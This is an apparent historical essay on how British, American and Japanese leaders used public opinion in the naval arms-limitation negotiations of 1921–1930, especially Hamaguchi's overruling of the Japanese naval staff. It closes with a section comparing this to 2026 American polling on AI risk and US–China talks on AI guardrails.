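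Hamaguchi's cabinet adopted these demands on 26 November, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. The ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, had warned in August that winning British and American consent was "totally impossible". Shidehara had told his ambassadors to stop being defeatist and try harder. The chief delegate, former prime minister Wakatsuki Reijiro, privately thought Japan could settle for 65 or 67 percent.

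Kato Kanji had been a naval adviser at Washington in 1921, when the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60 percent in capital ships. Kato Kanji was bitter that he had lacked public support there and was determined to have it this time. The Navy League, an alliance of pro-navy organizations, held meetings in schools and public halls, where naval officers explained why Japan needed 70 percent in heavy cruisers. The main opposing group, the Association for the Realization of Armament Reduction, was weak.

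The government unintentionally helped the navy with a new press law. Newspapers that covered politics had to pay a deposit, which they could lose by printing confidential documents or detailed guesses about government policy. Readers therefore learned little about the talks except what the navy's speakers told them. When William Castle arrived in Tokyo as American ambassador, he was surprised to find the public, the press and officials all opposed to anything less than 70 percent.

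Kato also tried to pressure his own government. On 5 February 1930 he asked Admiral Abo Kiyokazu, the navy's senior adviser in London, to send home "more and more telegrams about Anglo-American oppression". He expected them to stir up the public and force the cabinet to take a harder line. Wakatsuki, who had to negotiate, found the campaign embarrassing.

### Sixty percent or seventy

Wakatsuki concluded in London that holding out for the full demand would end in an angry break with Britain and the United States. Navy Minister Takarabe Takeshi, a fellow delegate, kept siding with the naval advisers against him. Wakatsuki began sending his most confidential messages through Matsudaira's embassy to keep them from the navy, but the navy's codebreakers read them anyway. When a Finance Ministry official spoke about the cost of ships, Rear Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku threatened to hit him.

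Senator Reed and Matsudaira worked out a compromise in private talks and completed it on 13 March.

| Class of ship | Japanese demand | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 70 percent of American tonnage | 60 percent |
| Light cruisers and destroyers | No separate figure | 70 percent |
| Submarines | 78,000 tons | 52,700 tons, equal to the United States |
| All auxiliary ships | 70 percent | 69.75 percent |

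A delay in American construction softened the ratio for heavy cruisers. The United States could have eighteen to Japan's twelve, but it agreed to start the last three one at a time, in 1933, 1934 and 1935, and to complete none of them before the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Until then it would have only fifteen, which gave Japan slightly more than 70 percent of American strength. The idea came from a Japanese diplomat, Saito Hiroshi. It let American officials tell the Senate that they had held Japan to 60 percent, while Yamanashi could say in Tokyo that Japan had in effect got 70.

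Most of the navy was unimpressed by the terms. Vice Admiral Sakonji Seizo, the chief naval adviser in London, supported arms limits but thought that Japan had won the least important of its three demands and lost the other two. Equality in submarines hardly mattered to Japan because it meant to use its submarines against the American battle fleet. The navy cared more that it would have a third less tonnage than it wanted. Kato said the Americans were offering the crust of a pie without the filling. The newspaper *Tokyo Nichi Nichi* called the terms a "beautiful gold lacquer lunch box containing gruel". Like Kato and his subordinates, it also called them the "American proposal", although a Japanese delegate had helped to write them.

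The public demand for 70 percent probably did get Japan better terms. Wakatsuki obtained more than he had privately considered enough, and Fanning thinks Japan came closer to its aims than any other government at the conference. Stimson had recognized that Wakatsuki could not make an unpopular decision before the Japanese general election on 20 February. But Japan's existing fleet also gave it a more solid advantage. The fleet had already reached 74 percent of American strength in auxiliary ships and more than 80 percent in heavy cruisers, so the Americans were asking Japan to stop building while they caught up.

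The pledge may also have been less convincing to the British than it looked. According to Hattori (2021), in *Japan at War and Peace*, they had decoded important Japanese Foreign Ministry telegrams. They may therefore have known how little hope Japan's own diplomats had of getting the full 70 percent.

### Hamaguchi overrules the staff

The election gave Hamaguchi's party a substantial majority in the lower house of the Diet, Japan's parliament. Few voters were probably choosing between 60 and 70 percent, since the cabinet was still publicly asking for 70. But they had supported a government that promised to restrain spending, and a naval race would have made that promise very hard to keep. The result also gave Hamaguchi a stronger claim than Kato to represent the country.

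On 14 March Wakatsuki and the other delegates telegraphed the government, asking it to accept the compromise. Wakatsuki was ready to resign if it refused, but Takarabe signed reluctantly. Five days later Kato visited Hamaguchi and argued against the terms for more than an hour. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State*, Castle passed on a newspaper report that Kato had ended by suggesting the government explore a political treaty covering the Pacific and Japan's relations with the United States over China. Japan had accepted 60 percent in 1921 in return for a ban on Pacific fortifications, and Kato may have had a similar trade in mind.

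Castle wanted to put the American case directly to Hamaguchi. In another telegram, he reported that Shidehara had evidently opposed this because the newspapers were watching closely and a sensational story about a meeting could do great damage. Shidehara instead passed on the American message privately. He was trying to prevent a backlash, since Hamaguchi would have found the compromise much harder to defend if he had seemed to accept it on an American ambassador's orders.

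Hamaguchi had an advantage over the staff because he was also acting as navy minister while Takarabe was in London. This meant no admiral sat in the cabinet who could oppose him or bring down the cabinet by resigning. Yamanashi and Hori disliked parts of the compromise but were willing to work for a settlement. Admiral Okada Keisuke, a former navy minister, helped them. He came from the same province as Kato and could talk to him as a senior colleague.

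On 25 March Hamaguchi told Yamanashi that he would not risk breaking up the conference, even if it cost him his office or his life. The next day two telegrams arrived from London. Wakatsuki again urged acceptance, but Takarabe had changed his mind and wanted to hold out. A press report from Tokyo, *Test for Statesmen*, said that Kato was threatening to resign and that the naval interests opposing the terms could wreck the cabinet.

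Hamaguchi saw the emperor on 27 March. Hirohito told him to make every effort to conclude the treaty quickly "in the interest of world peace". Asada writes that these words electrified Hamaguchi, who met Kato, Okada and Yamanashi later that day and hinted at the source of his new confidence. The emperor was supposed to stand above politics, so even a hint of his wishes was a powerful argument. Kato could not dismiss those wishes as political interference in naval affairs, as he could with a majority in the Diet.

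Kato then tried to see the emperor, but Suzuki Kantaro, the grand chamberlain and a former chief of the Naval General Staff, persuaded him to wait. By the time Kato presented his objections on 2 April, the cabinet had approved the terms and sent its instructions to London. The delay spared the emperor from choosing between his prime minister and his naval staff, but it gave the treaty's opponents a grievance against the court.

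In London, young officers talked of storming Takarabe's rooms and gave a civilian member of the delegation a bloody nose. Yamamoto told them to keep discipline, then urged Takarabe to resign in protest.

### The right of supreme command

After the government signed the treaty on 22 April, its opponents argued that the cabinet had infringed the emperor's right of supreme command by overriding Kato, the chief of the Naval General Staff. Ministers replied that the treaty concerned politics and the economy, so they had been right to instruct the delegates. The National Diet Library notes that Kato seems to have accepted the compromise at one point, which weakens the claim that the cabinet had simply ignored him.

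Inukai Tsuyoshi and Hatoyama Ichiro led the attack for the Seiyukai, the main opposition party, along with officers and right-wing groups outside the Diet. The argument was dangerous for a political party to encourage, because if the naval staff could veto a treaty signed by a Minseito cabinet, it could also veto one signed by a Seiyukai cabinet. Fanning thinks the party's leaders saw this and stopped short of fully endorsing the staff's position. Hattori gives them less credit, and treats their accusation as a threat to the foundations of party government.

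Some observers thought civilian politicians were winning. In early May, the Taranaki Daily News report *Japan and Naval Pact* (1930) called the cabinet's independence from the naval staff the most important step in breaking the political power of the army and navy. Most large newspapers came to support the treaty. Wakatsuki got a good reception when he returned to Tokyo, and the emperor praised him. The campaign for 70 percent had evidently not fixed public opinion permanently, since most Japanese newspaper readers seem to have adjusted within a few months.

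Many naval officers did not come to accept the treaty. Takarabe went home by way of Korea to let tempers cool, but a junior officer still met him with a dagger and called him a traitor. On 20 May Lieutenant-Commander Kusakari of the Naval General Staff killed himself in protest, according to *The Naval Pact*, a newspaper report. Kato refused to attend a farewell dinner for Castle and, as Time noted, kept a courtesy call from Takarabe to the five minutes that etiquette required. He left the staff in June but remained on the Supreme Military Council, a body of senior officers that was about to review the treaty.

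### The Privy Council gives way

On 23 July the Supreme Military Council told the emperor that the navy opposed keeping the treaty's limits after 1936. Hirohito had wanted an assurance that the navy's position would not bind Japan at the next conference, due in 1935. The navy also asked for about 500 million yen to make up for the limits with other ships and equipment, which threatened the savings Hamaguchi had promised. After long argument the two sides agreed on a smaller sum.

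The Privy Council received the treaty on 24 July. Hamaguchi did not claim that the cabinet alone had the right to approve it, because the war minister would probably have resigned and brought down the government. He allowed both houses of the Diet to debate the treaty, and argued that it left Japan secure, won goodwill abroad and prevented another cruiser race. Japan could ask for a better ratio at the next conference.

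A committee of the council questioned ministers for weeks without reaching a conclusion. Hamaguchi had the support of Saionji Kinmochi, the last of the elder statesmen who advised the emperor on choosing prime ministers, and of other senior figures at court. He finally presented his case before the emperor and the council, which voted unanimously for the treaty. The emperor ratified it on 2 October.

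This was a victory over both the council and the naval staff, but Hamaguchi had got his treaty through by avoiding any ruling on who could limit the navy, which left the constitutional question open. The dispute also lost him officers who had helped him. Kato and Suetsugu had lost their posts on the staff, but Yamanashi and Takarabe, who had carried out the government's policy, also left the ministry.

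### A broadcast and a shooting

On 27 October the British, American and Japanese governments deposited their ratifications at the Foreign Office in London. In a joint worldwide radio broadcast, Hamaguchi spoke from Tokyo, Herbert Hoover from Washington and Ramsay MacDonald from London. MacDonald hoped they had ended naval rivalry among the three countries for all time, according to the Hawera Star's *Naval Limitation* (1930).

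Hoover (1930), in *Remarks on the Deposit of the Instruments of Ratification of the Treaty*, told listeners that each nation had accepted the agreement "as affording adequate protection". That was true of the Japanese cabinet, but the navy's highest council had told the emperor three months earlier that it did not want the limits to continue. For Hamaguchi, sharing a broadcast with the British and American leaders was a sign of Japan's standing, but it also publicly linked him to the two governments his opponents accused him of obeying.

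Less than three weeks later, on 14 November, a right-wing nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station. He never fully recovered and died in August 1931. *Hamaguchi's Fight*, a newspaper article written before he died, attributed the attack to his efforts to give the cabinet the last word in advising the emperor on the armed services. Asada treats the shooting as the first in a series of political assassinations that the dispute set off.

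### Did the treaty cause the backlash?

Within a few years, the officers who opposed naval limits controlled the navy, and party government had collapsed. Asada argues that these events had their origins in the London settlement. Although the ministry won in 1930, the fight over the treaty exposed the split in the navy and strengthened the losing side. Osumi Mineo, who became navy minister in 1933, forced Yamanashi, Hori, Sakonji and other supporters of naval limits into early retirement. Japan later ended the Washington treaty and, in 1936, walked out of another naval conference in London.

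The treaty also remained a grievance. Naval officers killed Inukai, by then prime minister, on 15 May 1932. At their court-martial the next year, other officers and the press repeatedly attacked the treaty. Wakatsuki defended it in a speech that October, but soon stopped because he thought he was probably marked for assassination. On this view, Hamaguchi's success gave extremists a specific betrayal to avenge, and the supreme command argument gave them a legal case to use against any later cabinet.

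But the army, which the London treaty did not limit, dealt the largest blow to civilian government. In September 1931 officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in southern Manchuria, began seizing all of Manchuria on their own initiative. The same army had assassinated the Chinese warlord Zhang Zuolin in 1928, two years before the naval dispute. Hattori thinks the Manchurian crisis wrecked Shidehara's diplomacy, and blames the fall of party government partly on the parties' failure to settle how they would direct foreign policy.

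Fanning writes that many naval officers lost faith in cooperation with the West during the depression, as Western economies weakened and a new American tariff shut out many Japanese goods. Opposition to naval limits long predated the London treaty. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, describes it as strong and growing throughout the 1920s. Saito Makoto, the prime minister in 1933, traced the navy's troubles to Kato Kanji's hostility to the policy that Kato Tomosaburo had followed at Washington.

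Two other historians place the treaty dispute in this wider setting. Kobayashi Tatsuo's account appears in a volume that covers both the London conference and the Manchurian crisis. Ito Takashi's 1969 book examines how political groups allied with and opposed one another over the treaty. Asada objects that earlier studies of the conference relied mainly on the Navy Ministry's records and testimony and gave too little attention to the staff's views. This reliance calls for some caution, because officials who lost their careers to Kato's allies may have blamed those allies for too much.

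Manchuria and the depression explain more of the backlash than the treaty does. The Kwantung Army had its own aims and would probably have acted even if Japan had never signed the treaty. The treaty dispute had more effect inside the navy, where it helped Kato's allies push out the officers most likely to resist them. It also at least partly led to the shooting of Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had shown that he could overrule the armed services.

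Giving way to Kato in March 1930 might not have been safer. It would have confirmed that the naval staff could veto a treaty, and Castle had warned Shidehara that without an agreement the United States would fully resume its building programme. Hamaguchi had a better chance to limit the damage in November 1929, when he could have rejected a demand that his ambassador in London already considered hopeless. But the previous cabinet had approved it, and rejecting it would have meant fighting the navy before he had won an election.

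## Whether leaders followed opinion or led it

Hamaguchi had to overcome a public campaign that his own navy had started. Most other leaders in these negotiations had an easier task because they chose their terms first and then looked for public support.

### The six episodes compared

| Episode | Who acted first | Policy chosen before the campaign? | Use of opinion | Main audience | What changed |
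|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes's proposal, 1921 | Borah and peace groups on holding a conference; Hughes on its terms | The terms, but not the conference | Overruling hardliners | American public and Congress | A much lower ceiling on capital ships and a quicker agreement |
| British submarine appeal, 1921–22 | British delegates | Yes | Appealing to a rival's public | American public | A lower American proposal; no ban and no limit |
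| Geneva conference, 1927 | Coolidge | The ratio, but not the tonnage | Shifting blame | American and British publics | No treaty; more support in Congress for cruisers |
| MacDonald and Hoover, 1929 | Both governments, in private | Yes, for most terms | Overruling hardliners | American and British publics | Weaker opposition; few new terms |
| London conference, 1930 | MacDonald and Hoover | Yes, for most terms | Overruling hardliners, while restraining peace groups | American senators and voters | Probably easier ratification; no consultative pact |
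| Hamaguchi and the navy, 1929–30 | The naval staff and the Navy League | Yes, by the previous cabinet | Tying hands, then overruling hardliners | Japanese public, then the court | Better terms for Japan; a lasting grievance in the navy |

Judging by dates and effort, leaders mobilized public opinion about the terms far more often than they followed it. They were more likely to follow it on whether to negotiate at all. Congress pushed Harding into calling a conference, and MacDonald took office after promising voters disarmament. The Japanese case fits least well, because Admiral Kato Kanji's campaign, rather than any effort by Hamaguchi, limited Hamaguchi's room to negotiate.

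Officials could also use opinion hostile to disarmament. The Navy League, the main British lobby for a strong fleet, held a public meeting in February 1930, during the London conference. According to *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, the main speaker, Winston Churchill, wrote to Lord Balfour that the Foreign Office had informally told him beforehand that a speech threatening the government if it gave way any more "would be extremely welcome". Churchill's letter is the only evidence for this message, and he may have exaggerated it. The story is still plausible, even under a government elected on disarmament, because an angry meeting would have helped British delegates argue that Parliament would accept no further concessions.

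### Harding, Congress and political advantage

Two older books argue that American leaders followed public opinion. According to Birn, Charles Leonard Hoag's *Preface to Preparedness* (1941) describes how public opinion influenced the Harding administration's disarmament policy. John Chalmers Vinson's *The Parchment Peace* (1955) concentrates on the Senate. According to Perkins's summary in *John Chalmers Vinson. The Parchment Peace* (1955), the Senate and the executive disagreed, and the Senate's isolationist principles won in the Four-Power Treaty, which sharply limited American commitments in the Pacific.

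The votes on Borah's resolution support Hoag's account of why the conference was held. Vinson's argument is about the terms agreed there, mainly those of the Pacific treaty rather than the list of battleships. The two accounts are compatible, because senators who welcomed fewer battleships could still distrust a promise that resembled the League of Nations. Senate votes are also an imperfect measure of public opinion, since Borah and his colleagues had strong views of their own.

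Roger Dingman argues in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that governments sent negotiators to Washington mainly for political advantage at home. Harding had won the presidency by a record margin, but many people thought him a lightweight, and the fight over the League still divided his party. After giving in to Borah's resolution, he set out to regain the lead. He told Hughes that the Americans would talk sweetly at first, but that if the others refused, the message would be "God damn you, it's a race!" He told Navy Secretary Edwin Denby that he wanted a plan "sufficiently drastic" to convince the country he was honest and to secure support in Congress if European governments balked.

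These remarks suggest that the drama of Hughes's speech was partly Harding's idea and that Harding had prepared for a refusal. They are consistent with The National Interest's account of a dinner at which Lodge heard that the president felt "very strongly" about having six battlecruisers built.

Dingman and Hoag disagree less than they seem to. A president can gain popularity from a disarmament plan only if many people already want disarmament, so a leader seeking political advantage is often anticipating public opinion. The disagreement matters more for a plan's details, since Harding and Hughes could have chosen a different tonnage limit and still claimed to be carrying out the public's wishes.

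Political advantage also helps explain which leaders persisted. Dingman points out that no president or prime minister staked his prestige on the 1927 Geneva talks or tried to rescue them afterwards. In 1930 the three leaders were all fairly new in office and hoped for a notable achievement. They put senior civilians in charge of their delegations partly because they had studied what went wrong at Geneva.

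Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, is more sceptical that either negotiation or opinion changed much. It argues that governments mostly used treaties to lock in advantages or to give up ships they could not afford. Kato Tomosaburo, who had designed Japan's 8-8 fleet, said there was no chance of building it and he wanted to scrap the plan when he could. His statement is good evidence about Japan, and budget cuts had a similar effect in Britain. The argument is less persuasive about the United States, which gave up new ships it had already spent heavily on. Costlow also writes that Congress wanted to placate powerful peace organizations as well as balance the budget, so public pressure was one reason the ships had become unaffordable.

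### What a government could respectably say

Comparing conferences may miss slower kinds of influence. Lynch (1994), in *E.H. Carr, International Relations Theory, and the Societal Origins*, argues that peace movements helped establish norms, or shared standards for governments' rights and duties. Norms give leaders reasons and justifications for acting in a certain way and make other actions harder to defend, though they do not necessarily cause a decision. Lynch credits British and American movements with promoting limits on the right to wage war, the duty to try peaceful settlement first, and the idea that all states should take part in decisions about peace on equal terms.

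Lynch's article replies to the British historian E. H. Carr. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, Carr called peace campaigners utopians who applied rules suited to domestic politics to relations between states. He thought they wrongly assumed a natural harmony of interests, in which whatever benefited the prosperous benefited everyone. Lynch answers that Carr's description fits the free traders who dominated the British peace movement in the 1840s but fits their successors badly. By 1900 suffragists, trade unionists and social reformers had joined the movement, and many of them cared more about who took part in decisions than about free trade.

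International arbitration, in which governments submit a dispute to outside judges, shows how slowly such ideas could spread. A peace congress in London in 1843 drew 292 British delegates, 26 Americans and six from continental Europe. Governments largely ignored the congresses of that decade, and much of the press that covered them made fun of them. Half a century later, governments meeting at The Hague created an international court for arbitration. The campaigners cannot take all the credit, because international lawyers and the governments themselves had a large part in this, but a study of the 1840s alone would miss whatever the campaigners contributed.

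The Navy League's behaviour after the Washington conference is some of the best evidence that the standard had shifted. The League lobbied for British sea power, but for a time it found it easier to support naval limits than to oppose them. Its leaders praised the treaty's "noble aims" and said that only international agreement could replace competitive building. Five senior members resigned from its executive committee, and a former stalwart called the Navy League a "kitchen-maid" of the League of Nations Union, Britain's largest peace organization.

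The change did not last. In 1924 MacDonald's first government suspended work on a naval base at Singapore, and the Navy League returned to campaigning for a stronger fleet. By 1930 its speakers wished the London conference success and said they wanted peace, then warned against any further reduction. Lynch's argument explains why they began with peace much better than it explains how many cruisers they were prepared to give up, because people on both sides of that dispute could say they were working for peace. *Internationalism in a Divided World* argues more generally that recent historians have viewed the interwar peace movements too sympathetically, and gives more weight to how international tensions affected their work.

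### Naval talks as currency

Greg Kennedy doubts that British leaders shared the public's main reason for wanting disarmament. In *Britain's Policy-Making Elite, the Naval Disarmament Puzzle, and Public Opinion, 1927–1932*, he writes that people in Britain widely blamed the First World War on arms competition, especially the naval race with Germany. Ministers and officials worried more about disputes over oil, war debts, reparations, tariffs, the pound and the right to blockade an enemy. They wanted above all to keep Britain at the centre of the world economy, so they treated naval talks as "a form of currency" to gain the goodwill that might settle those disputes.

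MacDonald's bargain of 1929 seems to fit Kennedy's argument that Britain used naval concessions to win American goodwill. He gave way on cruisers but not on the right of blockade. The Geneva conference fits less well, since the Cabinet could also have offered naval concessions in 1927 but refused. Kennedy's argument still leaves a role for public opinion, because these concessions could win goodwill partly because so many American voters and legislators cared about the navy.

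Kennedy's documents show that officials were careful in how they handled the public. In February 1929 Austen Chamberlain told his ambassador in Washington that negotiations needed "the greatest reserve" and that the less public discussion, the better. But Robert Cecil and Foreign Office officials took women's influence on disarmament seriously, and Salisbury's advice in 1927 suggests a similar concern for public opinion. Ministers chose naval policy themselves, but they considered which refusals the public would tolerate.

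David French judges these ministers more favourably in his 2022 history of British strategy. Beiriger, in *David French. Deterrence, Coercion, and Appeasement*, reports French's view that experienced leaders such as Lloyd George, Balfour and Churchill combined older diplomatic methods with new movements for arms limitation, and were "in step with public opinion". Leaders could be in step with the public either by following it or by persuading it. The description also fits Balfour at Washington better than Churchill, who was willing to see the Geneva conference fail and attacked the London treaty.

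### Three unequal publics

Fanning concludes that organized citizens' groups had the most influence in the United States and the least in Japan. In the United States, parties were weak and an independent Congress debated policy in public, so campaigners could approach many decision-makers. British groups could also meet politicians and journalists, but a strong party in control of the government could ignore them. Japanese peace groups were small and new, worked under censorship, and faced a weak legislature.

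Even American groups won only partial victories, because their coalitions kept changing and officials adopted weaker versions of their demands. Their best opportunities came after the Geneva conference failed, after Hoover's election, and when American leaders disagreed about the consultative pact in 1930. The groups also limited themselves to arguing for disarmament in general terms and rarely pressed for changes to specific technical positions, partly because few of them understood the details. In Britain, the League of Nations Union preferred international limits on naval budgets and manpower to conferences about types of ship. This helps explain how leaders could follow public opinion on the goal of disarmament and still set the specific limits themselves.

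Fanning ranks organized pressure below memories of the war and the desire to save money as a cause of naval limitation. Politicians who remembered the war had their own reasons to avoid another. The public shared both motives, so it is often impossible to separate what leaders wanted from what they thought voters wanted.

Japan shows that Fanning's ranking applies to peace groups more than to opinion in general. Japan's Navy League had almost official status, and the censorship of its opponents did not restrict its own campaign. The closed political system made it hard for citizens to pressure the navy and easier for the navy to arouse them. Kato Kanji probably affected the terms of the London treaty more than any American peace organization did.

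These differences also hindered campaigns across borders. A review in Connections quotes the historian Thomas Davies on "the problem of incompatible views held by public opinion in different countries". Davies concludes that activists must educate the public, which the reviewer finds remarkably close to what the campaigners themselves believed. Education might not have helped in 1930, when well-informed people in Tokyo and Washington could disagree about heavy cruisers because the ships threatened them in different ways.

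### What experiments can add

In a 2022 undergraduate thesis, Raza finds that the American delegation and the public influenced each other. Historians of this period usually have to infer public opinion from newspapers, petitions and politicians' remarks. Raza counts forty-three appeals to public opinion and nine to the press in Asada Sadao's doctoral dissertation on Japan and the United States. Raza also criticizes diplomatic historians for tending to treat each country's opinion as a single thing. American reactions to the submarine appeal show why this is a mistake.

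Political scientists now use experiments to separate the public's influence on leaders from leaders' influence on the public. They can describe the same imaginary crisis to a group of legislators, randomly vary what each is told about public support, and compare their answers. They can show voters a policy with or without a leader's endorsement to test whether people adopt their leaders' positions. They can also tell some voters that a president made a threat and backed down, tell others that he stayed out from the start, and compare his approval in the two groups. In such experiments, legislators have tended to move towards the majority they were told about, and voters have tended to think less of a leader who abandoned a threat.

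None of this can establish what happened in the 1920s. A legislator in an experiment reads a clear figure for public support, while Hughes had bags of letters that a campaign had asked people to send. No one measured opinion before and after Hughes's speech or MacDonald's tour, so nobody can calculate how many minds either man changed. Leaders' beliefs about the public, which could influence policy even when they were wrong, are easier to trace because leaders recorded them in minutes and diaries.

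Experiments are most useful for studying public pledges. If leaders avoid making promises they expect to break, the archives will record few cases of voters punishing a leader for breaking one. A historian might wrongly conclude that voters do not punish broken promises.

The naval negotiators mostly avoided specific public pledges, as Reiter would expect. MacDonald and Hoover, for example, announced parity without saying how many ships that meant. The Japanese demand for 70 percent came closest to a binding pledge, but negotiators still found a formula that both governments could defend at home.

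Supporters did not always follow their leaders either. When the Navy League's officers embraced the Washington treaty, many ordinary members left. These members had joined because they cared about British sea power, so they were probably harder to persuade than most voters, but a leader who changes position may lose the most committed followers first.

### What separated success from failure

Publicity worked best when leaders addressed the people whose representatives had to approve the agreement. Hughes's speech helped silence American admirals, and Hoover's campaign in 1930 helped the London treaty through the Senate. Appeals to foreign publics achieved less. American letter-writers could not make France give up submarines, and MacDonald's welcome in New York gained him only a hint from Hoover about heavy cruisers.

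The successful leaders also had something to give up. Hughes offered unfinished battleships, and MacDonald offered cruisers. At Geneva the Americans had few new cruisers to offer, and the British would not concede first. France refused the proposed limits on submarines in 1921 and stayed outside the main limits in 1930. Both times, French ministers wanted promises of security in return, but the British and American governments would not offer enough.

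Finally, an agreement required leaders who were willing to overrule their navies. Hughes, Hoover, MacDonald and Hamaguchi all did so to some extent, while Coolidge and Baldwin left too much to their admirals in 1927. Publicity could make overruling the navy easier, but leaders still had to decide to do it.

Whether leaders bargained privately before or after going public seems to have mattered less. MacDonald and Hoover agreed on most terms before their public campaign, but Hughes announced his figures before bargaining. At Geneva, all three delegations kept their proposals secret before the conference opened, and this did not help.

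Six episodes cannot show which of these conditions was essential. The four more successful ones had a home audience, something to trade and a leader prepared to overrule the navy. The submarine appeal had none of these, and Geneva had only the home audience. The episodes therefore cover only three of the eight possible combinations of conditions. For example, none had a leader who was prepared to overrule the navy but had nothing to trade, so it is unclear whether such a leader would have failed.

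The episodes are also less separate than they look in the table. The submarine appeal took place during the Washington conference, and the last three episodes all concern the London treaty, so there were only three negotiations. Many of the same people took part, and the leaders of 1930 deliberately learned from the earlier conferences. Other differences could also explain the results. For example, Dingman notes that the British were intercepting both American and Japanese messages in 1930. Like the Americans in 1921, they had a better idea than their guests of what the other side might accept.

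The failure of the second London conference, which Japan left in January 1936, is consistent with the idea that agreements needed both public demand and committed leaders. Franklin Roosevelt and Stanley Baldwin did not commit their prestige to the conference, and the *Los Angeles Times* greeted its failure with "So now for a naval race!" But by then Japan had seized Manchuria and was insisting on full equality, and governments had begun to see warship building as a source of jobs. With so much changing at once, the failure cannot show how much public opinion mattered.

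The evidence most strongly supports a narrower claim that, in these three countries between 1921 and 1930, publicity did more to help leaders get agreements accepted at home than to win concessions abroad. Cabinet papers, diaries and the dates of the main concessions support this, as well as counts of successes. Testing whether it holds for other governments, or for weapons that voters understand less well than battleships, would require evidence from other cases.

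## Governments and public concern about AI risk

Artificial intelligence is a newer case that is still unfolding. In 2026 many Americans feared that powerful AI systems might escape human control, and even leaders of the companies building them called for a slowdown. A government that wants to limit AI can seek public support, as Hughes and MacDonald did for limits on warships, and it can also consult opinion polls, which were not available to them.

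### What Americans told pollsters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults that the research centre AP-NORC ran from 24 to 28 September. In it, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 percent too slowly, and about a quarter at roughly the right pace. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76 percent to 54 percent.

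Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on 30 September, found that 38 percent of respondents were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

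In a Public First poll of Americans for Politico between 13 and 15 September, 17 percent said AI was almost certain to cause human extinction, and another 46 percent saw a large or moderate risk. These figures come from *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by Russia's state news agency, Sputnik. In the same week, two employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent within ten years, so many respondents had probably just heard or read about the subject.

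How much people say they would give up for safety depends heavily on the wording of the question. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, offered a simple choice between safety and innovation. Quinnipiac asked a similar question, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Public First instead asked whether people would accept the United States falling behind other countries.

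| Choice offered | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | Safety, 76% | Innovation, 12% | *Trump and AI* |
| Safety, or staying at the forefront of AI innovation | Safety, 81% | Innovation, 14% | International Business Times |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Support, 86% | Oppose, 9% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
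| A pause on developing more advanced systems | Pause, 48% | Continue, 31% | Sputnik |
| Falling behind other countries to make systems safer | Acceptable, 43% | Take the risk to keep the lead, 37% | Sputnik |

The last row matters most for negotiations with China. A large majority for safety shrinks to a narrow lead when the question mentions other countries getting ahead, although different firms ran these surveys, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. A president who told Chinese negotiators that four-fifths of Americans demanded safety would be citing an easier question, which didn't mention other countries getting ahead. But none of these questions described a limit that both countries would observe. Support for that could well be higher than 43 percent, because neither country would have to fall behind.

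### Jobs, electricity bills and children

Other worries are at least as common as the fear of losing control of AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. About as many wanted high priority given to protecting workers, and slightly under half wanted it given to competing with China. In a June Pew Research Center survey, 71 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 percent two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*.

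Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, is more local. In a Quinnipiac survey of 1,397 adults in March, 65 percent opposed having one in their community. The most common reason was electricity costs, followed by water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. Candidates of both parties also campaigned on children's use of chatbots, as the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports.

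These concerns do not amount to support for any single policy. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. An agreement with China on the most powerful models would probably not save his job. A leader who took his worry as support for such an agreement would be making the same mistake as a politician in 1921 who took every complaint about taxes as support for the 5:5:3 naval ratio.

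Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five people in Britain say they are not fans of the big AI companies. Their concerns centre on privacy and trust, and half of them still use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. This is evidence of distrust in companies and products, but only weak evidence of support for international limits. Chinese opinion is harder to measure because censorship affects what pollsters can ask and what people are willing to answer, so an American negotiator has no reliable Chinese figure to compare with the American ones.

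### Trump changes his tone

President Donald Trump raised AI with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, months before the September polls. After their summit in Beijing in May, he told reporters that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". When asked which guardrails, he said the standard ones, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent added that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead.

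The protocol addressed misuse by people, which was the larger worry in the Quinnipiac survey. But the discussions took place before the survey, and there is no sign that either government was responding to voters.

In September Trump openly resisted public opinion on AI. Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reports that on the 14th he played down fears about AI and argued that the country had to beat China. The article cites a CNN analyst who thought this put him far out of step with voters. Two weeks later, 67 percent of adults in the AP-NORC survey disapproved of how he was handling AI.

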